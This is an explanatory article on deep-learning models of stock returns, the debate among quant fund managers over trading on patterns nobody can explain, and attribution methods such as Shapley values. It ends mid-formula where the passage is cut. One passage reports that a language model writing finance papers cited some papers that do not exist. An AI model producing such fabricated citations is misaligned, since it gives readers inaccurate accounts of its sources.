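# Interpretability of deep learning asset-pricing models, and whether practitioners need it

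## Deep learning models of asset returns and why they are hard to read

An asset-pricing model explains why some assets earn higher average returns than others. Economists use these models to study markets, and investment managers use them to forecast returns and build portfolios. The capital asset pricing model of 1964 explains a stock's return with a single variable, the return of the whole market, and has two numbers to estimate. Later models added a handful of factors, which are portfolios whose returns help to explain the returns of many stocks at once (such as small companies against large ones, or cheap shares against expensive ones). Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained deep neural networks for this purpose. These networks contain tens of thousands of estimated numbers, sometimes a million, and in the best-known comparisons they forecast better than the simpler models.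 They are also very hard to read, so a manager who buys a stock because a network ranked it highly often cannot say which features of the stock produced the ranking. People in the industry disagree about whether that matters.

### A linear forecast

Take a forecast of next month's excess return on a stock, meaning its return above that of Treasury bills. Use three characteristics, that is, measured properties of the company or its shares: size, book-to-market ratio (accounting value divided by market value) and momentum (the return over roughly the past year). Turn each into a rank among all stocks that month, running from −1 to +1. The linear model is then

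forecast = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × book-to-market + b₃ × momentum

and ordinary least squares finds the four numbers that make the squared forecast errors on past data as small as possible. Suppose b₃ comes out at 0.3%. A stock at the top of the momentum ranking then gets a forecast 0.3 percentage points a month higher than a stock at the median, and this holds whether the company is large or small, cheap or expensive. If a client asks why the model prefers one stock to another, the manager can multiply out the three terms, and the three differences add up exactly to the difference between the forecasts. The manager can also check each sign against economic reasoning and put a margin of error on each coefficient.

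This works as much because the model has few coefficients as because it is linear. Researchers have proposed hundreds of characteristics, many of them closely related. A regression on all of them can give two nearly identical characteristics large coefficients of opposite sign, and neither coefficient means much alone.

### Four deep designs

The feed-forward network directly replaces the linear regression, and Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, made it the standard benchmark. It has one or more hidden layers of "neurons" between the inputs and the forecast. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and passes the result to the next layer. The forecast is a weighted sum of the last layer. Without the hidden layers, the network would be a linear regression. Replacing negative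 sums with zero gives each neuron a threshold, so its response to last month's return can depend on the company's size. With enough neurons, the network can approximate any smooth relation between characteristics and returns. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the squared forecast error.

An autoencoder keeps the shape of a factor model, in which a stock's return is its exposure to each factor times that factor's return, plus noise. Traditionally the economist picks the factors. The same three authors, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *Autoencoder asset pricing models*, used networks for both halves. One network compresses the returns of all stocks in a month into a few factors, and another turns each stock's characteristics into its exposures. *Asset Pricing with Contrastive Adversarial Variational Bayes*, a conference paper from 2025, gives the model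 in one line:

return of stock i = β(characteristics of stock i) × g(returns of all stocks) + error

Here β and g are the two networks. The equation has no intercept, so a characteristic can raise a stock's expected return only by raising its exposure to some common source of movement. That makes the model easier to discuss than a plain forecasting network, but the factors have no names, and somebody still has to work out what each one represents. Liu (2021), in *Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models*, objected that the design leaves no room for mispricing, and built a model with separate networks for exposures, factor rewards and mispricing, each with a memory of earlier months.

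Other researchers train a network to estimate the stochastic discount factor (SDF), a single random variable that prices every asset. If M is the SDF and R is the vector of assets' excess returns, the expected value of M × R must be zero for every asset. Setting M equal to 1 minus the return of a portfolio with weights w turns this condition into E[R] = E[RR′]w, so w = E[RR′]⁻¹E[R]. Those weights give the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility), so estimating the SDF and finding that portfolio are the same task. With thousands of stocks, nobody can reliably estimate and invert E[RR′], so the network makes the weights a function of stock characteristics.

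In *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2024) trained two networks against each other. One estimates a stochastic discount factor (SDF), and the other finds the portfolios that this SDF prices worst. Training then adjusts the first network to price those portfolios better. In 2019 slides of the same title, they reported an annual out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 2.6, measured on data not used to fit or tune the model.

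In most of these models a stock's forecast or weight depends on its own characteristics and perhaps on the state of the economy, but not on the characteristics of other stocks. Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models*, dropped that restriction by using a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, in which the representation of a word depends on the words around it. Their simplest version fits on one line:

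w = A X λ, with A = X W X′

X is a table with a row for each stock and a column for each characteristic, and λ is a list of coefficients, one per characteristic. Without A, each stock's weight would be a weighted sum of its own characteristics, as in the regression. A, the "attention" matrix, contains a similarity score for each pair of stocks, and the estimated numbers in W determine which characteristics count towards that score. Multiplying by A replaces a stock's own book-to-market ratio with a blend of all stocks' ratios, in which similar stocks count more. The reason for blending is that one company's ratio is a noisy sign of its expected return, and similar companies' ratios carry some of the same information. The full version adds nonlinear steps and stacks up to ten blocks, and its results improved as it grew from about 100,000 parameters to about a million.

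### The benchmark study and what followed

Gu and colleagues (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2020) collected monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016, along with 94 characteristics for each stock and month. They also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight economy-wide variables, such as the Treasury-bill rate, and added 74 industry markers, for a total of 920 inputs. They used the first 18 years of data to fit the weights, the next 12 to choose settings such as the strength of penalties on large weights, and the last 30, from 1987 to 2016, to test the models. Once a year they refitted every model with another year of data.

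Their measure of accuracy was the out-of-sample R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared returns)

This compares the model with a forecast of zero for every stock. Comparing it with each stock's historical average instead would raise the monthly result by about three percentage points, because the historical average is such a poor forecast. They also tested each model by forming a portfolio every month that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, weighting stocks by market value.

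| Method | Monthly R² | Annual Sharpe ratio, long-short portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 3 characteristics | 0.16% | 0.61 |
| Linear regression with penalties (elastic net) | 0.11% | 0.39 |
| Linear regression on a few combined inputs (partial least squares) | 0.27% | 0.72 |
| Curves for each input, no interactions | 0.19% | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33% | 1.17 |
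| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40% | 1.20 |
| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39% | 1.35 |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36% | 1.15 |

An ordinary regression on all 920 inputs scored −3.46%, far worse than forecasting a return of zero. Fitting a separate curve to each characteristic, without interactions, gives a model that is easier to read than a network, but it did little for accuracy. Most of the networks' advantage therefore seems to come from combinations of characteristics.

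The networks' gain in accuracy over penalised linear models was only marginally significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The Sharpe ratios also overstate what an investor could achieve, because they exclude trading costs and the network portfolios turned over 110% to 130% a month. With all stocks weighted equally, the four-layer network's ratio rose to 2.45, but it fell back to 1.69 when the smallest companies, which cost the most to trade, were excluded.

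Gu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at three layers and concluded that "shallow" learning beats "deep" learning, probably because data are scarce and noisy. Peng and Wang (2026) dispute that in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*. They added residual links, which make each block of layers output its own input plus a correction, so a block that would not improve the forecast can pass its input through unchanged. They tested a network adapted to financial data, with up to 20 layers, on US data from 1963 to 2023. The deep versions had an average Sharpe ratio of 2.07 with residual links and 0.89 without, compared with 1.92 and 1.84 for the shallow versions.

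In their study, the closest counterpart to the original four-layer network had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, against 1.35 in the original study, although the characteristics, stocks and years all differ. Among shallow networks without residual links, the adapted design had a Sharpe ratio of 1.84, compared with 0.94 for the original design. The adaptations were engineering choices about how to rescale values between layers, what shape of threshold to use and how to penalise large weights. These choices had no economic content but roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio, which makes it harder to give an economic reason for the performance.

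Other models are large in a different way. Those in *APT or “AIPT”?* (Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, 2024), for example, have more factors than there are observations to fit them on. Researchers still disagree about whether this helps.

### Returns are mostly noise

Deep learning became known for its success with images and text. In their survey *Financial Machine Learning*, Kelly and Xiu (2023) give three reasons why asset returns are harder to model.

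Data are scarce. Peng and Wang's 3.57 million stock-month observations cover only 732 months. Stocks rise and fall together, so a thousand stocks in one month provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations. Gu and colleagues therefore compare the number of inputs with the number of months, not stock-months. Researchers also cannot collect more data at will, as they can with photographs, because they have to wait for each new month of returns.

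The signal in asset returns is weak, as economic theory predicts. If many traders could forecast a price rise, they would buy at once, and the price would rise today. The remaining price changes come mainly from news, which no model can predict. The best network in the table left 99.6% of the variation in monthly returns unexplained.

Patterns in returns also fade as people trade on them, unlike the patterns that identify a cat in a photograph. Liu points to earlier research in which the return advantages of small and of cheap companies shrank or vanished after these advantages became known. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the short positions of all the portfolios were essentially flat after 2000, which is consistent with fading patterns but doesn't prove that they faded.

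An R² of a fraction of one percent sounds worthless, but it isn't. The economists John Campbell and Samuel Thompson worked out what a forecast is worth to an investor who holds more of an asset when its forecast is high and less when it is low. If S is the Sharpe ratio from simply holding the asset and S* the ratio with the forecast, then

S*² = (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

with everything in monthly units. Take an asset with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.50. Dividing by the square root of 12 gives 0.144 a month, and the square of that is 0.0208. Add an R² of 0.4%, or 0.004, and divide by 0.996 to get 0.0249. The square root is 0.158, which is 0.55 a year. So the forecast improves the ratio by about a tenth. Forecasts of a whole index can be worth more, because the noise in individual stocks partly averages out: the three-layer network reached an R² of 1.80% for the S&P 500, enough by the same formula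 to lift a ratio of 0.51 to about 0.7.

An investor can get a much higher Sharpe ratio from a wide cross-section of stocks than from one asset, because the investor can place many bets at once and the errors partly cancel. By the formula, a monthly R² of 0.4% on an asset with an average return of zero gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.22. Forty independent bets of this kind would give a ratio √40 times as high, or about 1.4. Real stocks are far from independent, so an investor would need many more than forty of them to get the equivalent of forty independent bets. This arithmetic is rough and does not derive the 1.35 in the table, but it shows how a forecast that predicts any single stock very poorly can still support a good portfolio.

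### Where the opacity comes from

Neural networks are hard to read because it is difficult to find a short, accurate description of what all their weights do together. The weights themselves are open to inspection, which is why Gu and colleagues thought "black box" was in some sense a misnomer. A user with access to the model can look up every weight and, given enough time, recompute any forecast by hand.

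These models are hard to read mainly because the characteristics interact. In the three-layer network, a high return last month lowers the forecast for a small company roughly linearly. For a large company the relation is curved, and the effect appears mainly when last month's return was positive. So the effect of last month's return depends on company size, and this is only one pair of characteristics, with all the others fixed at their medians. The 94 characteristics form 4,371 pairs, and a network can combine five or ten characteristics at a time. Charts that rank the inputs by importance exist for all these models, but they don't show how the inputs combine. Removing the interactions would make the model readable, but it would also remove what seems to be most of its advantage.

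The number of parameters also makes these models hard to read. The three-layer network has 30,145: 32 × 921 leading into the first hidden layer, 16 × 33 into the second, 8 × 17 into the third, and 9 for the forecast. None of them has a meaning by itself the way b₃ does. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every forecast unchanged. Even the simple transformer of Kelly and colleagues, which they present as the interpretable version, has this problem to some degree. With 132 characteristics it has 17,556 parameters, and multiplying it out gives about 2.3 million three-way products of characteristics.

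The model also changes over time because most researchers refit it once a year, so an explanation of the 2005 model may not hold for the 2006 one. Peng and Wang start each year's training from the previous year's weights, which probably limits abrupt changes but does not rule them out.

Finally, the forecast usually comes from several networks. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different networks with different forecasts, and researchers average over runs to reduce the noise. Peng and Wang average ten networks for each of 37 test years, so their reported performance depends on 370 sets of weights. Averaging ten linear regressions gives another linear regression, with averaged coefficients, which is as easy to read as any one of them. But averaging ten networks gives a network ten times the size, and the ten may reach similar forecasts in different ways.

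### Who asks for an explanation

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is the extent to which a person can get reasons for the model's output, even without understanding them. The three-characteristic regression has both. A network that comes with a chart of its most influential inputs has some explainability but very little interpretability.

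Others define these terms differently. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, attribute a similar distinction to IBM but found no agreed definition of explainability among public bodies. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". For the OECD, it means that the people affected by an outcome can understand how the system reached it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is closer to interpretability as defined above. A chart of input importance might therefore meet the American definition but not the British one.

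Much of the disagreement arises because people have different audiences in mind. A researcher who builds a return model wants to know whether it has found a pattern in markets or a mistake in the data, such as an accounting figure that nobody could have known on that date. Answering that takes detail, down to single inputs and single months, and the researcher can tolerate technical output. Some researchers also want an economic mechanism, and Gu and colleagues stress that better forecasts alone do not supply one.

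A risk manager cares less about the reason behind any one forecast than about what the whole portfolio depends on and under what conditions it would lose money. The portfolio might, for example, amount to a large bet on small, illiquid companies or on falling interest rates.

The investment committee decides whether the strategy gets capital and whether it keeps that capital after a bad year. Its members need an argument that is short enough to discuss in a meeting and stays roughly the same from quarter to quarter, which is difficult when the model changes with every refit. Clients, such as pension fund trustees, want to know what they have bought, whether it matches what the manager promised, and why it lost money when it did, but they usually cannot check the answers.

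A regulator needs evidence that the firm understands and controls its model, in the form of documents, test results and people who are accountable for them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise international guidance for insurance supervisors, under which explanations should vary by audience, with auditors and supervisors getting more comprehensive technical information than policyholders.

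## Practitioners who trade on results and practitioners who require reasons

Two founders of quantitative funds disagree about whether a manager should trade on a pattern that nobody can explain. Cliff Asness of AQR Capital Management says his firm now does so, while Martin Lueck of Aspect Capital says he won't. Both men have used computer models to choose trades throughout their careers, and neither objects to machine learning.

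### How Asness changed his mind

Asness used to be cautious about machine learning. At a New York conference in November 2017, he said that it worried him, especially where data are limited. According to Risk.net's *AQR's Cliff Asness*, he also described a clear split over it between AQR's younger and older researchers.

AQR built its business on factors backed by an economic argument, such as value, which favours cheap shares. Asness partly used his own judgement to decide how much money each factor should get. BNN Bloomberg's *AQR's Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024) reports that in late 2019 he said it was time to put more into value, which then slumped against growth stocks during the pandemic. Also in 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *AI is still just statistics, says AQR's Cliff Asness*, he credited Bryan Kelly, AQR's head of machine learning and a co-author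 of several of the studies described above, with guiding his thinking.

By April 2025 machine learning supplied about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, and the firm was raising outside money for two machine-learning strategies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). Asness said that year that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines". He admitted that the fund was using patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain and was letting machine learning decide how much money to put into trades, according to a later account in the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI* (2026). He expected this to be harder to explain to investors in a bad period, but thought it "clearly worth it".

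"Surrendering" overstates the change. Other methods still supplied about four fifths of the fund's signals, and Asness said only that his researchers sometimes lacked an explanation. But the principle had changed, since AQR has said that not every trading signal needs economic theory behind it, according to the Bloomberg text in Climateer Investing's *AQR's "Hard to Believe" Study Spurs Clash* (2025).

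One argument for trading on results is that a manager can test a forecast against later returns but usually has no comparable test for a reason. Another is that the manager can limit risk by capping the size of each position, the exposure to any one industry and the amount of borrowing, without knowing why the model predicts a high return for a stock. A third is that requiring an explanation for every pattern would exclude patterns that people find hard to put into words. In the benchmark study by Gu and colleagues, those patterns (combinations of characteristics) seemed to provide most of the networks' advantage. AQR estimates that machine learning improves stock selection by 50% to 100% over a simple linear approach.

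Another argument against requiring reasons is that many of them are worth very little, because researchers often find the pattern first and the explanation afterwards. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, complain that journal referees and editors encourage this by asking for an "economic story" from authors who have found something interesting in the data but may be poorly placed to explain it. If reasons are produced this way, a manager who insists on them gets little more than reassurance.

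### Lueck's condition

Lueck told the Financial Times in April 2026 that he would not put his name, or his company's reputation, on positions he could not explain. "I need to have some kind of hypothesis I can hook my hat [on]," he said. He found Asness "persuasive", but had held the opposite view since long before deep learning. Lueck was one of the three founders of AHL, an early quantitative fund that Man Group later acquired. He left in 1995, partly because he wanted to tell investors more about what drove the models, which he calls a "black box".

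He is happy for language models to organise data, run tests and prepare presentations, but he opposes giving a computer a dataset and asking it to find relationships.

Trend followers would give up little to meet Lueck's condition, far less than a firm that ranks thousands of stocks on dozens of interacting characteristics. Lueck made his name in trend following, which buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. The hypothesis is that investors herd into and out of trades, so price moves tend to continue for a while. This hypothesis covers every position in the fund and implies that the fund should lose money in markets that keep reversing, but it doesn't explain why any particular price rose.

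### A thousand useless signals

The main scholarly argument for requiring a reason is that a signal's past returns can be due to luck. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 useless signals and accepts any whose past returns differ from zero at the 5% significance level. About 50 will pass by chance, each with a record of past profits.

If there are also 20 signals that really do predict returns, and the test detects a real signal 80% of the time, the researcher accepts 16 real signals along with the 50 useless ones. The table shows what happens to this mixture under different rules. The last column gives the future Sharpe ratio of the whole portfolio, before trading costs, as a multiple of the ratio for one real signal. It assumes that the signals are independent and equally volatile, and that the researcher puts the same amount into each one accepted.

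| Rule | Useless signals accepted | Real signals accepted | Share that are real | Portfolio Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test alone | 50 | 16 | 24% | 2.0 |
| Reason first, which removes 90% of useless and 25% of real signals | 5 | 12 | 71% | 2.9 |
| Reason first, which removes half of each | 25 | 8 | 24% | 1.4 |
| No reason, but a test 1,000 times as strict | 0.05 | 2 | 98% | 1.4 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Requiring a reason helps only if it removes a larger share of the useless signals than of the real ones. If people can find a story for a useless signal as easily as for a real one, the requirement shortens the list without improving it. A much stricter statistical test removes nearly all the useless signals, but also most of the real ones. An investor who trades every signal that passed the ordinary test does better than one who uses the stricter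 test, even though three quarters of those signals are useless, because the useless ones mostly dilute the profits. This supports trading on results, at least before counting the cost of trading 50 useless signals.

In practice the useless signals can look very good. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) presents a strategy that buys companies with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and sells short those with U. It earned nearly 6% a year beyond what its market risk would justify, gained nearly 50% in the financial crisis and needed very little trading. The strategy was found in data from 1963 to 1988, and it did even better from 1989 to 2015.

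The strategy's success in the later period doesn't prove that it works, because a large enough search will find strategies that pass even an out-of-sample test by luck. Grouping stocks by their first three ticker letters gives about 3,160 possible pairs of groups. At the 5% level, about 158 pairs would pass in the first period by luck, and one in forty of those would pass again in the same direction in the second. About four strategies with no value would therefore have an impressive record in both periods.

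Arnott and colleagues conclude that the economic reason must come before the test. They distrust explanations that come afterwards, because the researcher could easily have explained the opposite result too. They also want researchers to count everything they could have tried, so someone who starts with 20 variables and looks at a couple of interactions should count all 190 possible pairs. They are cautious about machine learning but not opposed to it. They say that a reasonable hypothesis should guide the choice of inputs, that a complex model should replace a linear one only if it outperforms it by an economically significant margin, and that the finished model "cannot be a black box".

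### Causes and stories

Marcos López de Prado, who works on quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, thinks that an ordinary economic rationale is too weak a requirement. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2022), he argued that nearly all published factor research reports associations without saying what causes what, and that without a causal theory the findings are probably false. He is also critical of firms founded by economists, and told Risk.net in *Some quant shops doomed to 'struggle'* that they form a theory and then select the data that help prove it.

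Luck is only part of his complaint. *A Protocol for Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) uses the term "factor mirage" for a strategy that looks statistically sound but rests on a causal mistake. Suppose that a company's quality has no effect on its stock's return, and that a researcher compares companies with equal valuations at the end of the month. High quality and a high return that month both raise a valuation, so the low-quality companies in the comparison must have had higher returns on average to reach the same valuation. The researcher's regression will show that low quality goes with high returns, and a longer sample will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

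A proper forecasting test would catch this mistake, since nobody knows month-end valuations at the start of the month. In general, a forecaster can make money from an association without knowing its cause, for as long as the association lasts. Knowing the cause is useful because it helps the forecaster identify what would end the association. CFA Institute (2025) similarly advises investors to justify every variable with economic logic and to watch for breaks in the causal relationship itself, because by the time a break shows up in performance, it is too late.

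López de Prado and Alexander Lipton gave value investing as their example in an interview with Informa. Value funds lost heavily between late 2017 and early 2022, and investors never got a clear explanation. Without a causal theory, the two men said, nobody knew why the funds should have done well. But value is among the most heavily theorised strategies in finance. Some respectable papers attribute its returns to risk, and others to investors' mistakes. Most managers would say that it satisfies a rule like Lueck's. If López de Prado is right that it had no adequate explanation, many of the reasons investment firms now use are also inadequate, and the contrast with AQR's unexplained patterns is smaller than it looks.

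### How theory-backed predictors fared

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, directly tested the value of reasons. They compared 173 return predictors from academic journals with the results of the most naive search they thought reasonable, which covered 29,315 accounting ratios. Each ratio divided one item by another, or the change in one item by the earlier level of another. For each published predictor, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the same years, which gave about 6,000 ratios each time. (The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and 2 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level.) Chen and colleagues then followed both groups after the original samples ended.

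The published predictors kept about 52% of their original returns and the mined ratios about 50%. Removing every ratio that was even slightly correlated with the published predictor made little difference. The most famous predictors did not clearly outperform the mined ratios either. Book-to-market earned 0.62% a month after its original sample, compared with 0.69% for mined ratios with similar records, while momentum earned 0.66%, compared with 0.48% for its own set of ratios.

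If every ratio were useless, about 1,450 would pass by luck. About 6,000 passed, so luck can account for at most roughly a quarter of them. The example of a thousand useless signals is reasonable for signals built from ticker symbols, but not for those built from company accounts.

Some kinds of explanation might still be better than others. If a high return is payment for bearing risk, it should last even after everyone knows about it, whereas investors can correct a pricing mistake once somebody points it out. But Chen and colleagues found that predictors with a risk explanation lost 71% of their returns after the sample ended, while the others lost 42%. The gap rests on 36 risk-based predictors and is only marginally significant, but the evidence that risk-based returns fade is very strong.

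Formal mathematics didn't visibly protect returns either. Returns held up worse the more rigorous the supporting model was, though only 25 predictors had a mathematical model and only 6 had one calibrated to match real data. One of the six models explained why companies that own a lot of property should have higher stock returns. From 2005 to 2022, that predictor earned 0.01% a month. Six cases are too few to establish that rigour does harm, but these results give no evidence that it helps.

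On these results, a published explanation is close to useless as a filter, but that doesn't make all economic reasoning useless. Chen and colleagues also mined ticker letters for signals, and the best performers earned about zero afterwards, although that search was only about a tenth as large. They prove that how far returns fade depends on how common good signals are in the searched data, not on the amount of searching. Similarly, doubling both the useless and the real signals in the table above leaves the share of accepted signals that are real at 24%.

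So the choice of where to search accounted for much of the result, and that choice had an economic reason. Companies report debts, inventories and sales because those figures bear on what a business is worth. The 94 characteristics in the benchmark study by Gu and colleagues likewise came from earlier research. A network trained on them has a good deal of human theory in its inputs, even when nobody can explain its output.

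Requiring a reason is a less reliable way to judge individual formulas, because a committee that does so can reject a good signal. Arnott and colleagues cite a search through 2.1 million strategies that left 17 survivors, one of which divides a measure of debt issuance by the rent that a company has committed to pay four years ahead. They take such odd formulas as a sign that the survivors are flukes. Chen and colleagues also report odd formulas, including one that divides the yearly change in a company's assets by its earlier operating expenses. This ratio has no obvious rationale, but stocks that scored low on it beat stocks that scored high by 0.96% a month from 1963 to 1990, and by 0.90% from 1991 to 2021. It probably works because it indirectly measures how fast a company is expanding, and researchers later published that effect under its own name.

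### Reasons stated in advance

Defenders of the economic rationale can fairly say that Chen and colleagues tested the wrong thing. Arnott and colleagues ask for a reason *before* the test, but a journal article rarely proves when its author thought of the explanation. Many of the published reasons may be the after-the-fact stories that Arnott and colleagues warn against.

Such stories have become very easy to produce. Novy-Marx and Velikov screened about 30,000 accounting signals down to 96 that passed strict statistical tests, then had a language model write three complete papers about each one, 288 in all. The three versions gave different economic explanations for the same result, with citations, a few of them to papers that do not exist. Nobody tested whether experts would have found all three explanations equally convincing, so the exercise doesn't quite prove that a good story is available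 for anything. Still, an investment committee can learn almost nothing from the fact that a fluent story exists.

In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) required a language model to write down an accounting formula, the direction in which it should predict returns and the economic mechanism before seeing the result. The model made proposals over seven rounds, reading the results of each round before starting the next. Of its 280 proposals, 159 were significant in the predicted direction, compared with about 7 expected by chance. In the first round, before any feedback, 44% passed this test. But only 38 of the 159 added anything when the researchers tested the signals together, and about 6 to 9 passed the strictest checks, which included corrections for multiple testing and comparisons with 209 known predictors.

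The first round's results are impressive, but they are weak evidence that stating a reason in advance works. The model's training data presumably included much of the literature on which characteristics predicted returns in those same decades, so some of its hypotheses may have been recalled from that literature. The later rounds also show how quickly a procedure that starts with a reason turns into one that fits the reason to the results. The model first proposed that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns, but the data strongly showed the opposite. It then proposed that the intensity of research spending was what mattered, rebuilt the signal and got a good result on the same historical data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an in-sample search and rely on the later checks for that reason.

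Human researchers have the same problem. Arnott and colleagues point out that anyone who writes down a hypothesis about the stock market today has lived through much of the history used to test it. A clean comparison would need hypotheses recorded on a known date and then many years of new returns, and none of these studies has that.

### Where Asness and Lueck still differ

Neither man's position depends on how journals choose explanations, and both could accept all of this evidence without changing how they trade. They disagree more about the gains and risks of using an unexplained model.

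The case for giving up explanations depends on whether models that people can read earn less, and how much less. Kelly argues that very large models forecast better, and Asness assumes a substantial gain when he calls the trade-off "clearly worth it." If the gain is small, AQR is giving up its explanations for very little.

Knowing why a strategy works may help a manager stop using it in time, since returns are so noisy that a track record can take many years to show that it has stopped working. A trend follower, for example, can at least ask whether investors are still herding. Lueck thinks that understanding matters most in periods of market stress, according to Hedgeweek. But value managers also had reasons for their strategy and still could not say what had gone wrong.

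Will clients stay through losses that nobody can explain to them? Asness made his remark in what he called "a very good period".

If someone could recover a true reason from a network after training it, Lueck could trade on the network's predictions without giving up his condition. The explanation would have to describe what the network was really doing, not just be another story that happened to fit.

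## Explaining a finished model by crediting its inputs

Some practitioners think a manager can trade on an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its forecasts afterwards. Bianchi (2025) made this case in *Explainable AI Methods in Finance*, a talk for quantitative investors, calling the trade-off between performance and interpretability "a false choice". He described firms whose best models never reach a portfolio because risk committees won't approve a £100 million position that nobody can explain.

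The main method is feature attribution, which divides a forecast among the model's inputs. In Bianchi's example, a model forecasts that a stock will return 1.6% next month. Feature attribution starts from a historical average of 0.2%, adds 1.2 points for momentum and 0.6 for low volatility, and subtracts 0.4 for a high price relative to earnings. The manager can then tell the chief investment officer that the fund owns the stock mainly for its momentum and accepts the high valuation as a known risk. State Street (2020), a bank whose research arm developed one of the methods below, also argued that investors trust such predictions more easily once they understand them.

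Researchers compute these credits in several ways, and a very small model is enough to show how the methods work and where they differ. Suppose each stock has a momentum score m and a volatility score v, each equal to +1 or −1 with the same probability and independent of the other. The forecast in percent is

forecast = 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v + 0.6mv

The last term is an interaction, so momentum raises the forecast when volatility is high and slightly lowers it when volatility is low. A stock with both scores at +1 has a forecast of 1.7%. The average forecast over all four kinds of stock is 0.5%.

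### Removing or shuffling an input

One way to measure an input's importance is to remove it and see how much worse the forecasts get. In their benchmark study, Gu, Kelly and Xiu set a characteristic to zero, the median rank, for every stock, left the model's weights unchanged and recorded the fall in R². They averaged the falls over the yearly refits and rescaled them so that all the importances summed to one.

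Suppose actual returns follow the small model's equation plus noise. Setting m to zero removes the terms 0.4m and 0.6mv from the forecast and raises the average squared error by 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Setting v to zero raises it by 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. These increases add up to 0.92, but setting both scores to zero raises the error by only 0.56, because each separate increase includes the whole interaction. Rescaling the importances to sum to one hides this double counting.

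Another option is to shuffle the input, so that each stock gets the momentum score of another stock chosen at random. Shuffling momentum raises the error by 1.04, and shuffling volatility raises it by 0.80. These are exactly twice the earlier increases, because the model now receives false information instead of none. Neither method changes the model.

Researchers can also delete the input and retrain the model from scratch, which instead tests whether the remaining inputs can replace it. A model may rely heavily on one measure of trading volume yet perform almost as well when retrained without it, because another measure takes its place.

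### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a forecast with respect to an input is the rate at which the forecast changes when that input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Gradients take little computation for a neural network, because training already uses gradients. Gu and colleagues used the sum of squared gradients as a second measure of input importance for their networks. Chen, Pelger and Zhu ranked the inputs of their SDF network by the average absolute gradient of the portfolio weights.

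In the small model, the gradient for momentum is 0.4 + 0.6v, which is 1.0 for a high-volatility stock and −0.2 for a low-volatility one. The gradient for volatility is 0.2 + 0.6m, which is 0.8 for a high-momentum stock and −0.4 for a low-momentum one. The average absolute gradient is 0.6 for both scores. Squaring the gradients before averaging gives 0.52 for momentum and 0.40 for volatility, which ranks momentum first. So two reasonable summaries of the same gradients can give different rankings, even for a model with four coefficients.

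A gradient also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a stock. If a neuron is below its threshold, its gradient is zero, even though a larger change in the input would switch it on. Integrated gradients, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, deal with this by following the forecast all the way from a baseline to the stock in question:

credit for an input = (stock's value − baseline value) × average gradient along the straight line between them

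Suppose both scores are zero at the baseline and +1 for the stock. Between those two points, the gradient for momentum rises steadily from 0.4 to 1.0 and averages 0.7, while the gradient for volatility rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and averages 0.5. Because each score changes by 1, these averages are the credits. They sum to 1.2, the difference between the stock's forecast of 1.7 and the baseline forecast of 0.5. The credits always sum to the difference between the two forecasts, but someone has to choose the baseline, and a different choice would give different credits.

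### Shapley values

The most widely used method of crediting inputs comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, treats the model's inputs as the players and the forecast as the winnings.

The method needs a forecast for every subset of the inputs. Let F(S) be the average forecast when the inputs in subset S have this stock's values and the other inputs take values drawn from the data. For a stock with both scores at +1, the four averages are:

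| Inputs fixed at the stock's values | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Momentum only | 0.9 |
| Volatility only | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.7 |

Now fix the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. If momentum comes first, it adds 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9) and volatility adds 0.8 (from 0.9 to 1.7). If volatility comes first, it adds 0.2 and momentum adds 1.0. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

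- momentum: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- volatility: (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5

The score that comes second picks up the whole interaction of 0.6. Each score comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3 of the interaction on top of its own effect of 0.4 or 0.2. Adding these credits to the average forecast of 0.5 gives 1.7.

With n inputs, the credit for input a is

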